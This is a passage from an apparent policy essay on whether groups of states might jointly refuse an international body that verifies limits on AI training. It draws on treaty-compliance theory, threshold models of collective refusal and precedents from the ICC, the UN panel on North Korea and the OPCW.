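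Japan's decision to stop importing ivory suggests why a state would want others to refuse with it. In 1989 the members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species banned commercial trade in ivory. The treaty let any member opt out, and Japan was a major trader. But the United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its Environment Agency supported the move "to avoid isolation in the international community", as Chayes and Chayes recount in *On Compliance* (1993). Hong Kong did opt out, but only for six months. If several large importers had held out together, Japan would have had much less reason to fear isolation.

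### Management or enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had held senior government posts, think that states rarely defy a treaty on purpose. They assume that states tend to comply, but admit that nobody can prove it. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

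Chayes and Chayes base the assumption on how governments work. Ministries save effort by following a rule instead of repeatedly weighing whether to follow it. Before a country signs a treaty, its officials have usually spent years fitting the text to its interests. Once the treaty is in force, anyone who proposes to break it must persuade colleagues who regard following the rules as normal. Chayes and Chayes also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which there was a serious question whether the government would keep an inconvenient commitment.

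If defiance is rare, most violations must have other causes. Chayes and Chayes name ambiguous treaty wording, a lack of capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help, so punishing them would not have worked.

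Ambiguity caused more trouble in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The treaty required each country to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react. The next radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was 700 kilometres from the border and faced inland. After years of argument, during which the treaty stayed in force, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

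According to Chayes and Chayes, other parties usually bring a state into compliance by asking questions, offering help and rebutting its excuses one by one, until it must either conform or openly break its word, which even powerful governments find uncomfortable. They would handle most non-compliance this way and reserve sanctions for the few egregious cases.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this may only mean most treaties require very little. Governments choose which rules to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on rules that they expect members to break. The paper gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made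 no cuts, and finds equally few. She concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, but hers may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. A cut of 5 per cent holds if each side punishes cheating for two periods. Even if the punishment lasts for ever, no cut deeper than about 37 per cent will hold. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but wherever states gain by cheating on one another, an agreement holds only if a violator would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating.

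American arms control fits this account fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at the number the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, where the rules did become deeper, governments gave up their power to veto rulings against them, and the World Trade Organization made retaliation almost automatic.

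The START treaty on strategic weapons is harder to explain, since it cut warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody knows how many warheads Moscow would have kept without the treaty. The reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in their measure, which always requires a guess about what states would have done if they had not signed.

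Downs and colleagues also describe something close to a joint refusal. Eleven international commissions set fishing rules that many states ignored until shortly before the paper was written. The worst offenders were often developed countries that could have monitored their catches if they had wanted to. Nobody had to organise this, because each government saw little reason to make its fishermen obey rules that other countries would probably break.

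### Which account fits limits on AI training?

The two MIRI drafts would be deep agreements for a few states and shallow ones for most. The United States and China would have to stop training models of a size that companies were already training in 2025. A country without a frontier developer would give up an option it wasn't using and would mainly have to find and register its chips.

Chayes and Chayes are probably the better guides for that task. They separate treaties that govern a state's own conduct from treaties that oblige it to control private behaviour. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so any government can obey a ban on atmospheric tests by doing nothing. A promise to cut sulphur emissions requires laws, regulators and power stations that obey them. Limits on AI training resemble the sulphur case, because companies own many of the chips and a government may not know where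 they all are. Even capable governments miss things. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries controlled such exports. An AI body that treated every missing chip as defiance would soon antagonise governments that were trying to comply.

Someone who runs ten thousand chips for several days can hardly have misread the treaty. There might be room for argument about what counts as a single run, but here the temptation to cheat matters more. MIRI warns that a state may race for superintelligence if it thinks it can arrive before others can stop it. A simple calculation shows why future punishment might fail to deter such a state. If next year's losses count for a fraction d of this year's, then:

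value today of a permanent penalty = yearly penalty × d ÷ (1 − d)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor d at 0.95, which makes a permanent penalty of 1 a year worth 19 today. If a violator thinks it has an even chance each year of getting so far ahead that nobody can punish it any longer, d halves to 0.475 and the same penalty is worth only about 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but a government that expects to escape punishment within a year or two has little reason to fear a long penalty.

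Chayes and Chayes expect states to insist on stricter compliance where national security is at stake, and they think a treaty could collapse after an egregious violation by a major power. The radar at Krasnoyarsk did not threaten the basic bargain of the ABM Treaty, so the United States could argue about it for years. Whether it could be as patient about an illegal training run depends on how much harm one run can do. Anyone who shares MIRI's fears will want penalties ready in advance, but people who expect the harm to be limited and reversible can rely much more on persuasion.

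Both schools cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success that supports their view. From 1954 an international convention limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but nobody could measure discharges far out at sea, and captains routinely broke the rules. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast water tanks on new tankers. Almost every owner complied, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy for shipping authorities to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

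The tank requirement for oil tankers probably needed two advantages to work. Inspectors could easily check the equipment, and other states could detain tankers that entered their ports. A limit on chips has the first advantage, since inspectors can count chips more easily than FLOP. It lacks the second, because data centres don't travel to other countries. Other states can withhold new chips, but they cannot detain the ones a violator already has.

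Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons in eight respects, including verification. This is a preliminary working paper, and its claim that verification is impossible would be wrong if inspectors could reliably monitor chips. Its point about economic incentives is stronger, since a large AI model has commercial value that a warhead lacks.

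### Why states leave punishment to others

If deep limits need penalties, someone has to impose those penalties. Punishment is a public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a violation harms ten states, and each would gain 1 if it stopped. Any one of them could stop it with an embargo that costs that state 3 in lost trade. The ten together would gain 10 for a cost of 3, but a state that acts alone pays 3 and gains 1, so each waits for another to act.

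A state with a large enough stake will act even if no other state does because, as the economist Mancur Olson recognised, a party will provide a public good alone when its own benefit exceeds the cost. Chayes and Chayes conclude from this that people overestimate the danger of free-riding. Their examples mostly involve the United States, whose threats of trade sanctions persuaded Japan to join a temporary halt to whaling. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States also imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the trade disputes it took to the world trade body between 1974 and 1994. Such enforcement depends on one powerful government, which picks the cases that matter to it, so weaker states have grounds to call the penalties unfair.

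Even a powerful government may hold back from punishing a violator because it may need the violator's support later on another matter, or because it fears a long exchange of retaliation. Downs and colleagues add that in trade, leaders know they may want to break the rules themselves one day, when a domestic industry demands protection, so they agree on penalties low enough to make that possible. Governments that hope to build advanced AI later could be lenient for the same reason.

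The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s suffered from some of this reluctance. American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations, but domestic politics made it harder for them to respond. The United States was also over the limit. The treaty allowed it to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* each weighed close to 36,000.

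Punishing a group is harder still. In the example above, if nine states share the cost of an embargo on one refuser, each pays a third of a unit. Embargoes on five refusers would cost 15 units, and the five remaining states would each pay 3. This ninefold increase makes it more tempting for each loyal state to do nothing or join the refusal.

### How one refusal could become ten

Refusal can spread through a group even if most of its members would never have started it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a hundred people in a square who might riot. The more people riot, the smaller each rioter's chance of arrest, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins him, and eventually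 all hundred are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins in. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The same reasoning applies to ten members of an AI treaty. Each member that still cooperates imposes a penalty of 1 on every refuser, so when n members refuse, each refuser faces a total penalty of 10 − n. A state refuses if complying would harm it more than that penalty would. Complying might expose its commercial secrets or force it to give up a lead over a rival. The numbers below are invented.

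| State | Cost of complying | Others already refusing | Penalty if it refuses too | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9.5 | 0 | 9 | Refuse |
| B | 8.5 | 1 | 8 | Refuse |
| C | 7.5 | 2 | 7 | Refuse |
| D to J | 6.5, falling by 1 each time to 0.5 | 3, rising to 9 | 6, falling to 0 | Refuse |

State A would refuse even if no other state did. Its refusal lowers the penalty B would face to 8, which is less than B's burden of complying, so B refuses too. Each refusal lowers the penalty for the next state, until even J, for which complying is almost no burden, refuses because no state is left to punish it.

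If B's cost were 7.5 instead of 8.5 and nothing else changed, A would still refuse, but B would comply because the penalty for refusing, 8, would be higher than its cost of complying. All the other states would then comply too. The average cost of complying would fall only from 5.0 to 4.9, but the number of refusers would fall from ten to one. An observer who saw nine states comply might conclude that the treaty was secure, even though all ten would refuse if B's cost were 8.5.

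B and C now both have a cost of 7.5. If they refuse together, the penalty drops to 7 because there are three refusers. Both are then better off refusing, and so is D, whose penalty would be 6 against a cost of 6.5, and then everyone else. B and C don't need a binding pact, because refusing is the best choice for either one once it believes the other will refuse. A private conversation or a joint statement could be enough to create that belief. The same ten states can therefore settle at one refuser or at ten. The economist Thomas Schelling found such multiple outcomes in similar models, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

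Either of two changes would start the cascade without any agreement between B and C. First, A could be a great power that supplies four of the ten units of penalty, with the other nine states supplying the remaining six equally. After A refuses, B faces a penalty of 5.3, which is less than its 7.5 cost of complying, and the refusal spreads to all ten. Second, A's refusal could make restraint more dangerous for everyone else, because A is now free to build AI that the others have given up. If that adds slightly more than 0.5 to B's cost of complying, B refuses too. MIRI similarly warns that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a violator.

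### Limits of the threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) points out that Granovetter's original article offered no empirical tests. The original article also assumed that people act as soon as their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early, acted too late or changed their minds. A little randomness made the outcome less sensitive to a single gap in the thresholds and could start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

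This matters for the version in which B and C keep complying. A change of government or a misread speech could make either state refuse when it would comply in the model. Under Macy and Evtushenko's equation, at the lower of their two main noise levels, B and C would each have about a 12 per cent chance of refusing in any round. If one refused, the other could follow. The gap that stopped the cascade might therefore only delay it, although states can also return to compliance.

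The ten-state version has further weaknesses. It assumes that loyal members always punish refusals, although each has reason to leave that to others. It ignores any benefit from the treaty itself, so J abandons an agreement that may be protecting it. It also assumes that every state sees every refusal, but governments watch their allies and neighbours more closely than distant countries, and some refusals are not made public. Most importantly, nobody has measured these losses for real governments, which may not know their own until a request arrives. The model shows how small differences could produce very different results, but it does not estimate the probability that states would refuse an AI body.

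### What a refusal reveals

Before governments punish a refusal, they want to know whether the state is hiding something. Suppose that 10 per cent of the states facing inspection are violating the treaty. Violators refuse 90 per cent of the time, because inspectors would expose them. Compliant states refuse 5 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect a military secret. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 go to violators, of which 90 refuse, and 900 go to compliant states, of which 45 refuse. That makes 135 refusals, and violators account for 90 of them:

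chance of a violation after a refusal = 90 ÷ (90 + 45) = 67%

A refusal has raised suspicion from 10 per cent to 67 per cent. This does not prove a violation, but it might persuade cautious governments to support sanctions.

Now suppose that compliant states refuse in solidarity with others, and do so 80 per cent of the time. Violators still refuse 90 times, but compliant states refuse 720 times:

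chance of a violation after a refusal = 90 ÷ (90 + 720) = 11%

The body has learned almost nothing from the refusal, since it already suspected 10 per cent of these states. Violators behave exactly as before, but there are now eight innocent refusers for every violator.

If ten states refuse and each independently has an 11 per cent chance of violating the treaty, the chance that at least one is violating it is still about 69 per cent. The body would have good reason to suspect cheating but not to accuse any particular state. Sanctions on all ten would fall mostly on innocent states, and sanctions on only one would probably target the wrong state.

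A violator therefore gains from recruiting innocent states to refuse with it, preferably by appealing to a principle they sincerely hold. Their refusals reduce the number of states willing to punish the violator and make punishment harder to justify. Chayes and Chayes rely on persuasion to isolate the wilful offender, and joint refusal makes that harder too.

The percentages here are assumptions, and other evidence could change the result considerably. A satellite image of a building with a large power supply would count against its owner however many neighbours refused. The timing of a refusal also matters. If a group has opposed all inspections for years, one more refusal reveals little, but if a state admitted inspectors until they asked about one building, they have some reason to suspect that building.

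### Why governments might refuse an AI body

No government has ever faced a request from an AI verification body, so any account of why governments would refuse one is partly conjecture. Some motives have clear precedents in other treaties, and a few already appear in officials' statements about AI.

| Possible motive | In other treaties | In AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection by a great power | Documented | Conjectured |
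| Dependence on a great power's chips or cloud computing | Documented for other kinds of dependence | Conjectured |
| Perceived double standards | Documented | Partly documented, for China |
| Fear of espionage | Documented | Documented for theft of models, conjectured for inspectors |
| Unequal access to AI's benefits | Documented for other technologies | Conjectured |

The best evidence about AI concerns China's suspicion of American proposals. In 2024 the two countries met in Geneva to discuss AI's dangers. According to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, the Chinese delegation treated the American worry about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials regard any American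 initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". He was describing a rival's motives, so his word is not conclusive. Later in 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, so the suspicion does not rule out every agreement.

Americans are suspicious too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, said people in the American AI community wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications hides a programme to build human-level AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that Beijing was as uninterested in such AI as it claimed. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race with a single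 winner. The presidents have since agreed to a dialogue, but a dialogue doesn't require either government to trust an inspector. The United States and China could both refuse the same body, without being allies, because each thinks the rules favour the other.

Smaller states might object to the two MIRI drafts because both favour great powers on the executive council. A government without a guaranteed seat could ask why the countries that created the danger should judge everyone else. India has long made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons.

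Some states would feel pressure to follow a great power's decision because it protects them or because they depend on it. Iran could expect Russia and China to veto new UN sanctions, and a country that hosts a great power's data centres might expect similar help. Chayes and Chayes recall how the United States used other states' dependence in the 1970s, when its pressure ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants that could have produced plutonium. MIRI argues that the United States and China could use the same kind of influence to induce most countries with many advanced chips to join an AI treaty, because those countries rely heavily on trade and technology from one or both powers. But if either power refused inspections, its customers might have to choose between complying with the treaty and receiving more chips. They would be the states in the threshold model that have more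 to lose by complying as soon as A refuses.

The American eavesdropping in Iraq and Iran's worry about new strikes make the fear of espionage easier to document, at least outside AI. AI inspectors would see companies' training code, and the White House is already worried about theft by other routes. In an April 2026 memo, reported by the Los Angeles Times, it accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving the campaigns. It would probably object to a Chinese inspector in an American data centre.

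Unequal access to AI's benefits could matter most to countries that have little AI of their own. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had to offer developing countries money for the cost of complying, and developing countries made the same demand on a much larger scale in the climate negotiations. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies. It also expects companies to lobby against joining if firms elsewhere can undercut them, and it suggests that such reluctance could be "contagious". This prediction comes from advocates of a treaty and has no data behind it yet, though the fishing commissions had a similar problem.

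States with different motives can refuse together. Granovetter observed that two people with the same threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before they join in, may have nothing else in common politically. A government with a secret training run could sign the same protest as one that fears spies and one that fears offending its chip supplier, and all three would give the same reasons.

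## When have groups of states refused together?

States have acted together against an international body in at least three ways. The members of the African Union agreed not to arrest a president wanted by the International Criminal Court. Russia, with China abstaining, vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that had begun to report on Russia's dealings with North Korea. At the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, a group around Russia and Syria tried and failed to stop the majority from expanding the organisation's powers.

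The cases are few, and they are known because somebody refused, so they can't show how often a group that might have refused complied instead. None is a direct precedent for several governments shutting inspectors out of their own territory at once.

### The African Union and Omar al-Bashir

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has no police, so it asks its member states to arrest suspects who enter their territory. In March 2009 its judges issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over atrocities in Darfur. Sudan had never joined the Court, but the UN Security Council had referred Darfur to it in 2005. The warrant was a request for any country Bashir might visit to act against another state's leader, which is closer to a call for sanctions than to a request for an inspection.

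The African Union (AU) first asked the Security Council to suspend the case against Bashir for a year, as Article 16 of the Court's treaty, the Rome Statute, allows. The AU thought the warrant was harming peace talks in Sudan. The Council did not act, and on 3 July 2009, at a summit in Sirte, Libya, the AU's leaders decided that members "shall not cooperate" in Bashir's arrest and surrender. The African Union's *Decision on the meeting of African States Parties to the Rome Statute* (2009) gives the Council's failure to act on the request as the reason.

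The decision cited Article 98 of the Rome Statute, which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would violate the immunity of another country's officials, rather than telling states to break the statute. But under Article 27, a suspect's office does not protect him from the Court. Lawyers could reasonably disagree in 2009 about which article applied to a president whose country had never joined the treaty, so a government could refuse to arrest Bashir and still claim to respect it.

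Libya organised the decision. The Libyan hosts surprised other delegations with a new draft, and leaders argued over it heatedly, according to an Associated Press report reproduced by Sudan Watch (2009). Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader and the AU's chairman that year, backed the text, according to the Mail & Guardian's *AU to shelter al-Bashir from war crimes warrant* (2009). Libya had not joined the Court. Thirty African states had, according to SAnews' *AU leaders will not extradite Al Bashir* (2009). The AU then had 53 members, so 23 governments with no duty to arrest Bashir had a say in telling the other 30 not to arrest him. Only Chad entered a reservation.

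A year later, Chad became the first ICC member to host him. It had made peace with Sudan in the meantime, which seems to have mattered more than its earlier objection. Kenya hosted him a month after Chad did, followed by Djibouti and Malawi in 2011, Nigeria in 2013, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014, South Africa in 2015 and Uganda in 2016. These eight states were about a quarter of the Court's African members.

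The AU declared that Chad, Kenya and Djibouti had been carrying out their obligations to it when they received Bashir. Its founding treaty allows sanctions on members that ignore its decisions, so a government that arrested him risked being penalised by other members.

Some governments accepted that risk. Botswana said soon after the summit that it would still honour the warrant. Malawi's next president, Joyce Banda, refused to let Bashir attend an AU summit there in July 2012, citing the likely cost to an economy that relied on foreign aid. The AU moved the summit to Ethiopia, which was not a member of the Court. A Kenyan judge also ordered Bashir's arrest if he came back. In June 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it heard the case, but his plane took off from a military airfield before the judges had finished.

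The ICC's judges found against the hosts in a series of rulings that began with Malawi and Chad in December 2011. They later ruled against Jordan, which belongs to the ICC but not the AU and had received Bashir in 2017. They rejected the immunity argument each time but changed their reasons. In 2011 they held that heads of state have no immunity before an international court, and in 2014 that the Security Council had removed Bashir's immunity when it referred Darfur to the Court. The Court's appeals judges returned to the first reason in the Jordanian case on 6 May 2019. By then the AU's decision was almost ten years old, and Sudan's army had overthrown Bashir the month before.

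The rulings had few consequences for the hosts. The Court reported several of them to the Security Council, which took no action. The judges chose not to report South Africa, partly because they doubted that a report would secure its cooperation. The refusal protected Bashir while he was in power, and the generals who removed him kept him in Sudan instead of sending him to The Hague. The Court's work on Darfur continued, however, and in October 2025 it convicted a militia leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, of crimes there.

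### Hosts who acted without an agreement

Other governments have since ignored ICC warrants without the backing of a collective decision. In March 2023 the Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. Mongolia, an ICC member that lies between Russia and China, received him in September 2024. A government spokesperson told Politico that Mongolia bought 95 per cent of its petroleum products and over a fifth of its electricity from its neighbours. Mongolia told the Court that a serving president has immunity, as the AU had argued. The judges rejected this argument on 24 October 2024 and referred Mongolia to the assembly of the Court's members.

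Hungary was more openly hostile to the Court. In November 2024 the judges issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, over the war in Gaza, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, invited him the next day. When Netanyahu arrived in April 2025, Hungary's government announced that it would leave the Court, which it called political. It gave formal notice on 2 June. Because a withdrawal takes effect only after a year, Hungary still had to arrest him during the visit, and in July the judges found that it had failed to do so.

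At least one more member followed when Tajikistan hosted Putin in October 2025. There is no sign that the three governments coordinated. Mongolia and Tajikistan depend on Russia, while Orbán was a political ally of Netanyahu. All three could see that Bashir's hosts had suffered little, which may have been enough for each to refuse on its own.

The warrants still restricted the two leaders. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023 after months of argument over whether South Africa would have to arrest him. A count of refusals would include his visit to Mongolia but not this cancelled trip. The South African case suggests that the Court had some influence even over a government that had let Bashir leave.

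### Russia's veto of the North Korea panel

The UN's monitors of the sanctions on North Korea were easier to remove than the Court, whose opponents could ignore its warrants but could not vote to close it. The Security Council created a panel of eight experts in 2009 to analyse information about violations for its sanctions committee, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. The panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it.

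According to the United States, the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for 14 years. Security Council Report (2024) noted that the Council postponed the 2024 vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation. Thirteen members then voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The panel closed at the end of April.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's representative said the sanctions had lost touch with reality, hurt ordinary North Koreans and, unlike other sanctions, had no end date. He also accused the panel of printing biased information and analysing newspaper headlines. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year, which South Korea called an unacceptable condition. The sponsors had made other concessions, including a promise to keep the panel's midterm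 report confidential.

The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had started to report on Russia's own violations. North Korea was supplying Russia with shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had voted for. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed".

Russia's complaint that the sanctions had no end date had some substance, and China shared it. But the sanctions had been open-ended in all the years when Russia voted to renew the panel. By 2024 Russia had started buying the weapons, so the American account explains the timing better. Because Russia's veto was enough to close the panel, China could abstain and let it close without having to defend the decision.

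The United States began looking for an alternative within weeks. On 16 October 2024 it announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade between North Korea and Russia. According to the report, Russian ships carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition out of North Korea in 2024. A second report, that October, covered cybercrime.

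The team can pool its members' intelligence and publish what it likes, and no veto can end it. But it lacks the panel's official standing. The Council had urged all UN members to supply the panel with information, while nobody outside the eleven governments has been similarly urged to help the team. Its reports are not UN documents unless a member state circulates them, and a government that dislikes the findings can dismiss them as the work of North Korea's adversaries. The panel's findings were harder to dismiss that way because it had included Russian and Chinese experts. Neither body could add a name to the sanctions list, because that requires the agreement of every member of the Council's committee, including Russia.

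The replacement was possible because the panel had never worked inside North Korea. Its experts used shipping records, satellite images, interviews and tips from governments, all of which eleven rich countries can gather themselves. Those countries could not replace a monitor inside a data centre in the same way, because the new monitor would also need the host's permission.

### The losing side at the chemical weapons inspectorate

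Russia had ended an investigation by veto before. In 2015 the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons, set up a joint team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017, according to the arms control blog The Trench. The OPCW could still confirm that an attack had happened, but it had no mandate to name the attacker.

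Britain and ten other states then took the question to a meeting of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 governments supported the request for a special session, as required. On 27 June 2018 the members adopted the decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), which instructed the secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

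The opponents were well organised. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft. Russia and China withdrew their own rival text in favour of one from Burundi. None of the amendments won more than 23 votes, and the British draft passed by 82 votes to 24.

Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, argued for Russia that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, that assigning blame is part of that power, and that the OPCW could gain the authority to assign blame only through an amendment to its treaty. Syria called the decision politicised and without legal basis. The British side relied on a clause that requires the members' conference to oversee the treaty and promote its purpose. That clause is broad enough to make the decision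 defensible, though it does not mention naming culprits. The practical weakness of Russia's argument was that if only the Council could assign blame, nobody could blame Syria, because Russia would veto any investigation that did.

The 24 states that voted against the British draft were divided over the amendments. India opposed Kazakhstan's amendment and Botswana opposed three of the five, yet both voted against the draft. Cuba, Algeria and Azerbaijan supported all five amendments but were not among the 24. A decision of this kind needs two-thirds of the votes for and against, so with 82 in favour, 42 votes against would have blocked it. The Swedish research institute SIPRI counted 26 abstentions, and Russia would have won if 18 of those states had voted no.

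The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had probably carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had not cooperated with them or given them access. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, but Syria missed the deadline. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office, as the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out. France had led the proposal, which had 46 supporters. The suspension was the OPCW's first of a member since its founding in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021).

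The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The country lists in the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) show how the 24 states that opposed the 2018 decision voted this time.

| Vote in April 2021 | Opponents of the 2018 decision |
| --- | --- |
| Against (10) | Belarus, Bolivia, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Tajikistan |
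| Abstained (8) | Burundi, India, Laos, South Africa, Sudan, Uganda, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| In favour (2) | Botswana, the Philippines |
| No vote recorded (4) | Cambodia, Eritrea, Namibia, Venezuela |

Five other states joined the ten: Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Zimbabwe and the State of Palestine. To block the suspension, Russia would have needed 29 of the 34 abstainers to vote against it, compared with 18 of 26 for the decision in 2018. The two votes were on different questions, so the drop from 24 opponents to 15 doesn't prove that the group was breaking up. Some governments may have objected to a new power in principle but been unwilling to defend Syria after investigators had used it. Mexico, Nigeria and four other states moved the other way, from supporting the 2018 decision to abstaining in 2021.

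The opponents also failed to block the investigators' funding. OPCW members approved it in November 2018, and in 2020 they passed the 2021 budget by 103 votes to 14.

None of these votes gave inspectors access to Syria's hidden sites. The secretariat verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared, but Syria concealed the rest of its programme until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government cooperated, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, Newsday reported. The OPCW suspects that Syria had about 100 sites beyond the 26 it first declared.

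The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states as co-sponsors, according to the German broadcaster DW. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first. In November 2025, the members relaxed that condition by allowing the Council to consider "any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says that this sets no precedent.

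### Two walkouts that did not spread

The 2018 vote gave reason to expect worse. Kalamanov said the decision threatened the treaty's "very existence" and promised "appropriate measures". In a Reuters report carried by The Moscow Times (*Russia Envoy*, 2018), a Russian envoy questioned the organisation's future. A walkout by Russia, China and Iran would have ended inspections in three large chemical industries.

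Russia never left the OPCW. It later lost its seat on the Executive Council, but its delegation still exercised a right of reply as an observer at the Council's March 2026 session (OPCW, 2026). Russia could oppose the investigators from inside the organisation at little risk, since they had no power to enter Russia or to punish anyone. Leaving would have ended its access to other states' declarations and made it look as though it had weapons to hide.

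The International Criminal Court came closer to a cascade of withdrawals. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all moved to leave within a few weeks in October 2016, and commentators predicted that many other African states would follow. The African Union adopted a withdrawal strategy the following January, although several members objected to it. By then the Gambia's president had lost an election, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal. South Africa withdrew its notice after a court there ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave. Of the three, only Burundi left, in October 2017.

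In the threshold model, removing one or two early refusers can stop everyone who would have followed them. That may have happened here, or perhaps nobody else was close to leaving. The next group to announce a departure was much smaller and had closer ties. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, three military governments that were already allied, declared together in September 2025 that they would quit the Court.

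### How well the threshold model fits

| Case | Organiser | Likely motives | Did the group hold? | Did the body's work stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bashir warrant | Libya, through the AU | Perceived double standards; regional ties | Partly: eight African members hosted him, others refused | No, but Bashir stayed free |
| Putin and Netanyahu warrants | Nobody | Dependence on Russia; political alliance | There was no group | No |
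| North Korea panel | Russia | Self-protection; protection of a partner | One veto was enough | Yes, until others replaced it |
| OPCW votes on Syria | Russia, with help from its partners | Protection by a great power; legal objections | A core of ten did | No, but Syria withheld access |

Of the cases here, Bashir's visits to his eight African hosts come closest to a refusal that spread from state to state. Each visit went unpunished, which should have made the next government less afraid to host him. But only about one new host was added each year, and most received him for a summit or an inauguration, so the timing of these events explains the sequence about as well as a declining fear of punishment does. Most African members never had to choose whether to arrest him, because he did not visit them.

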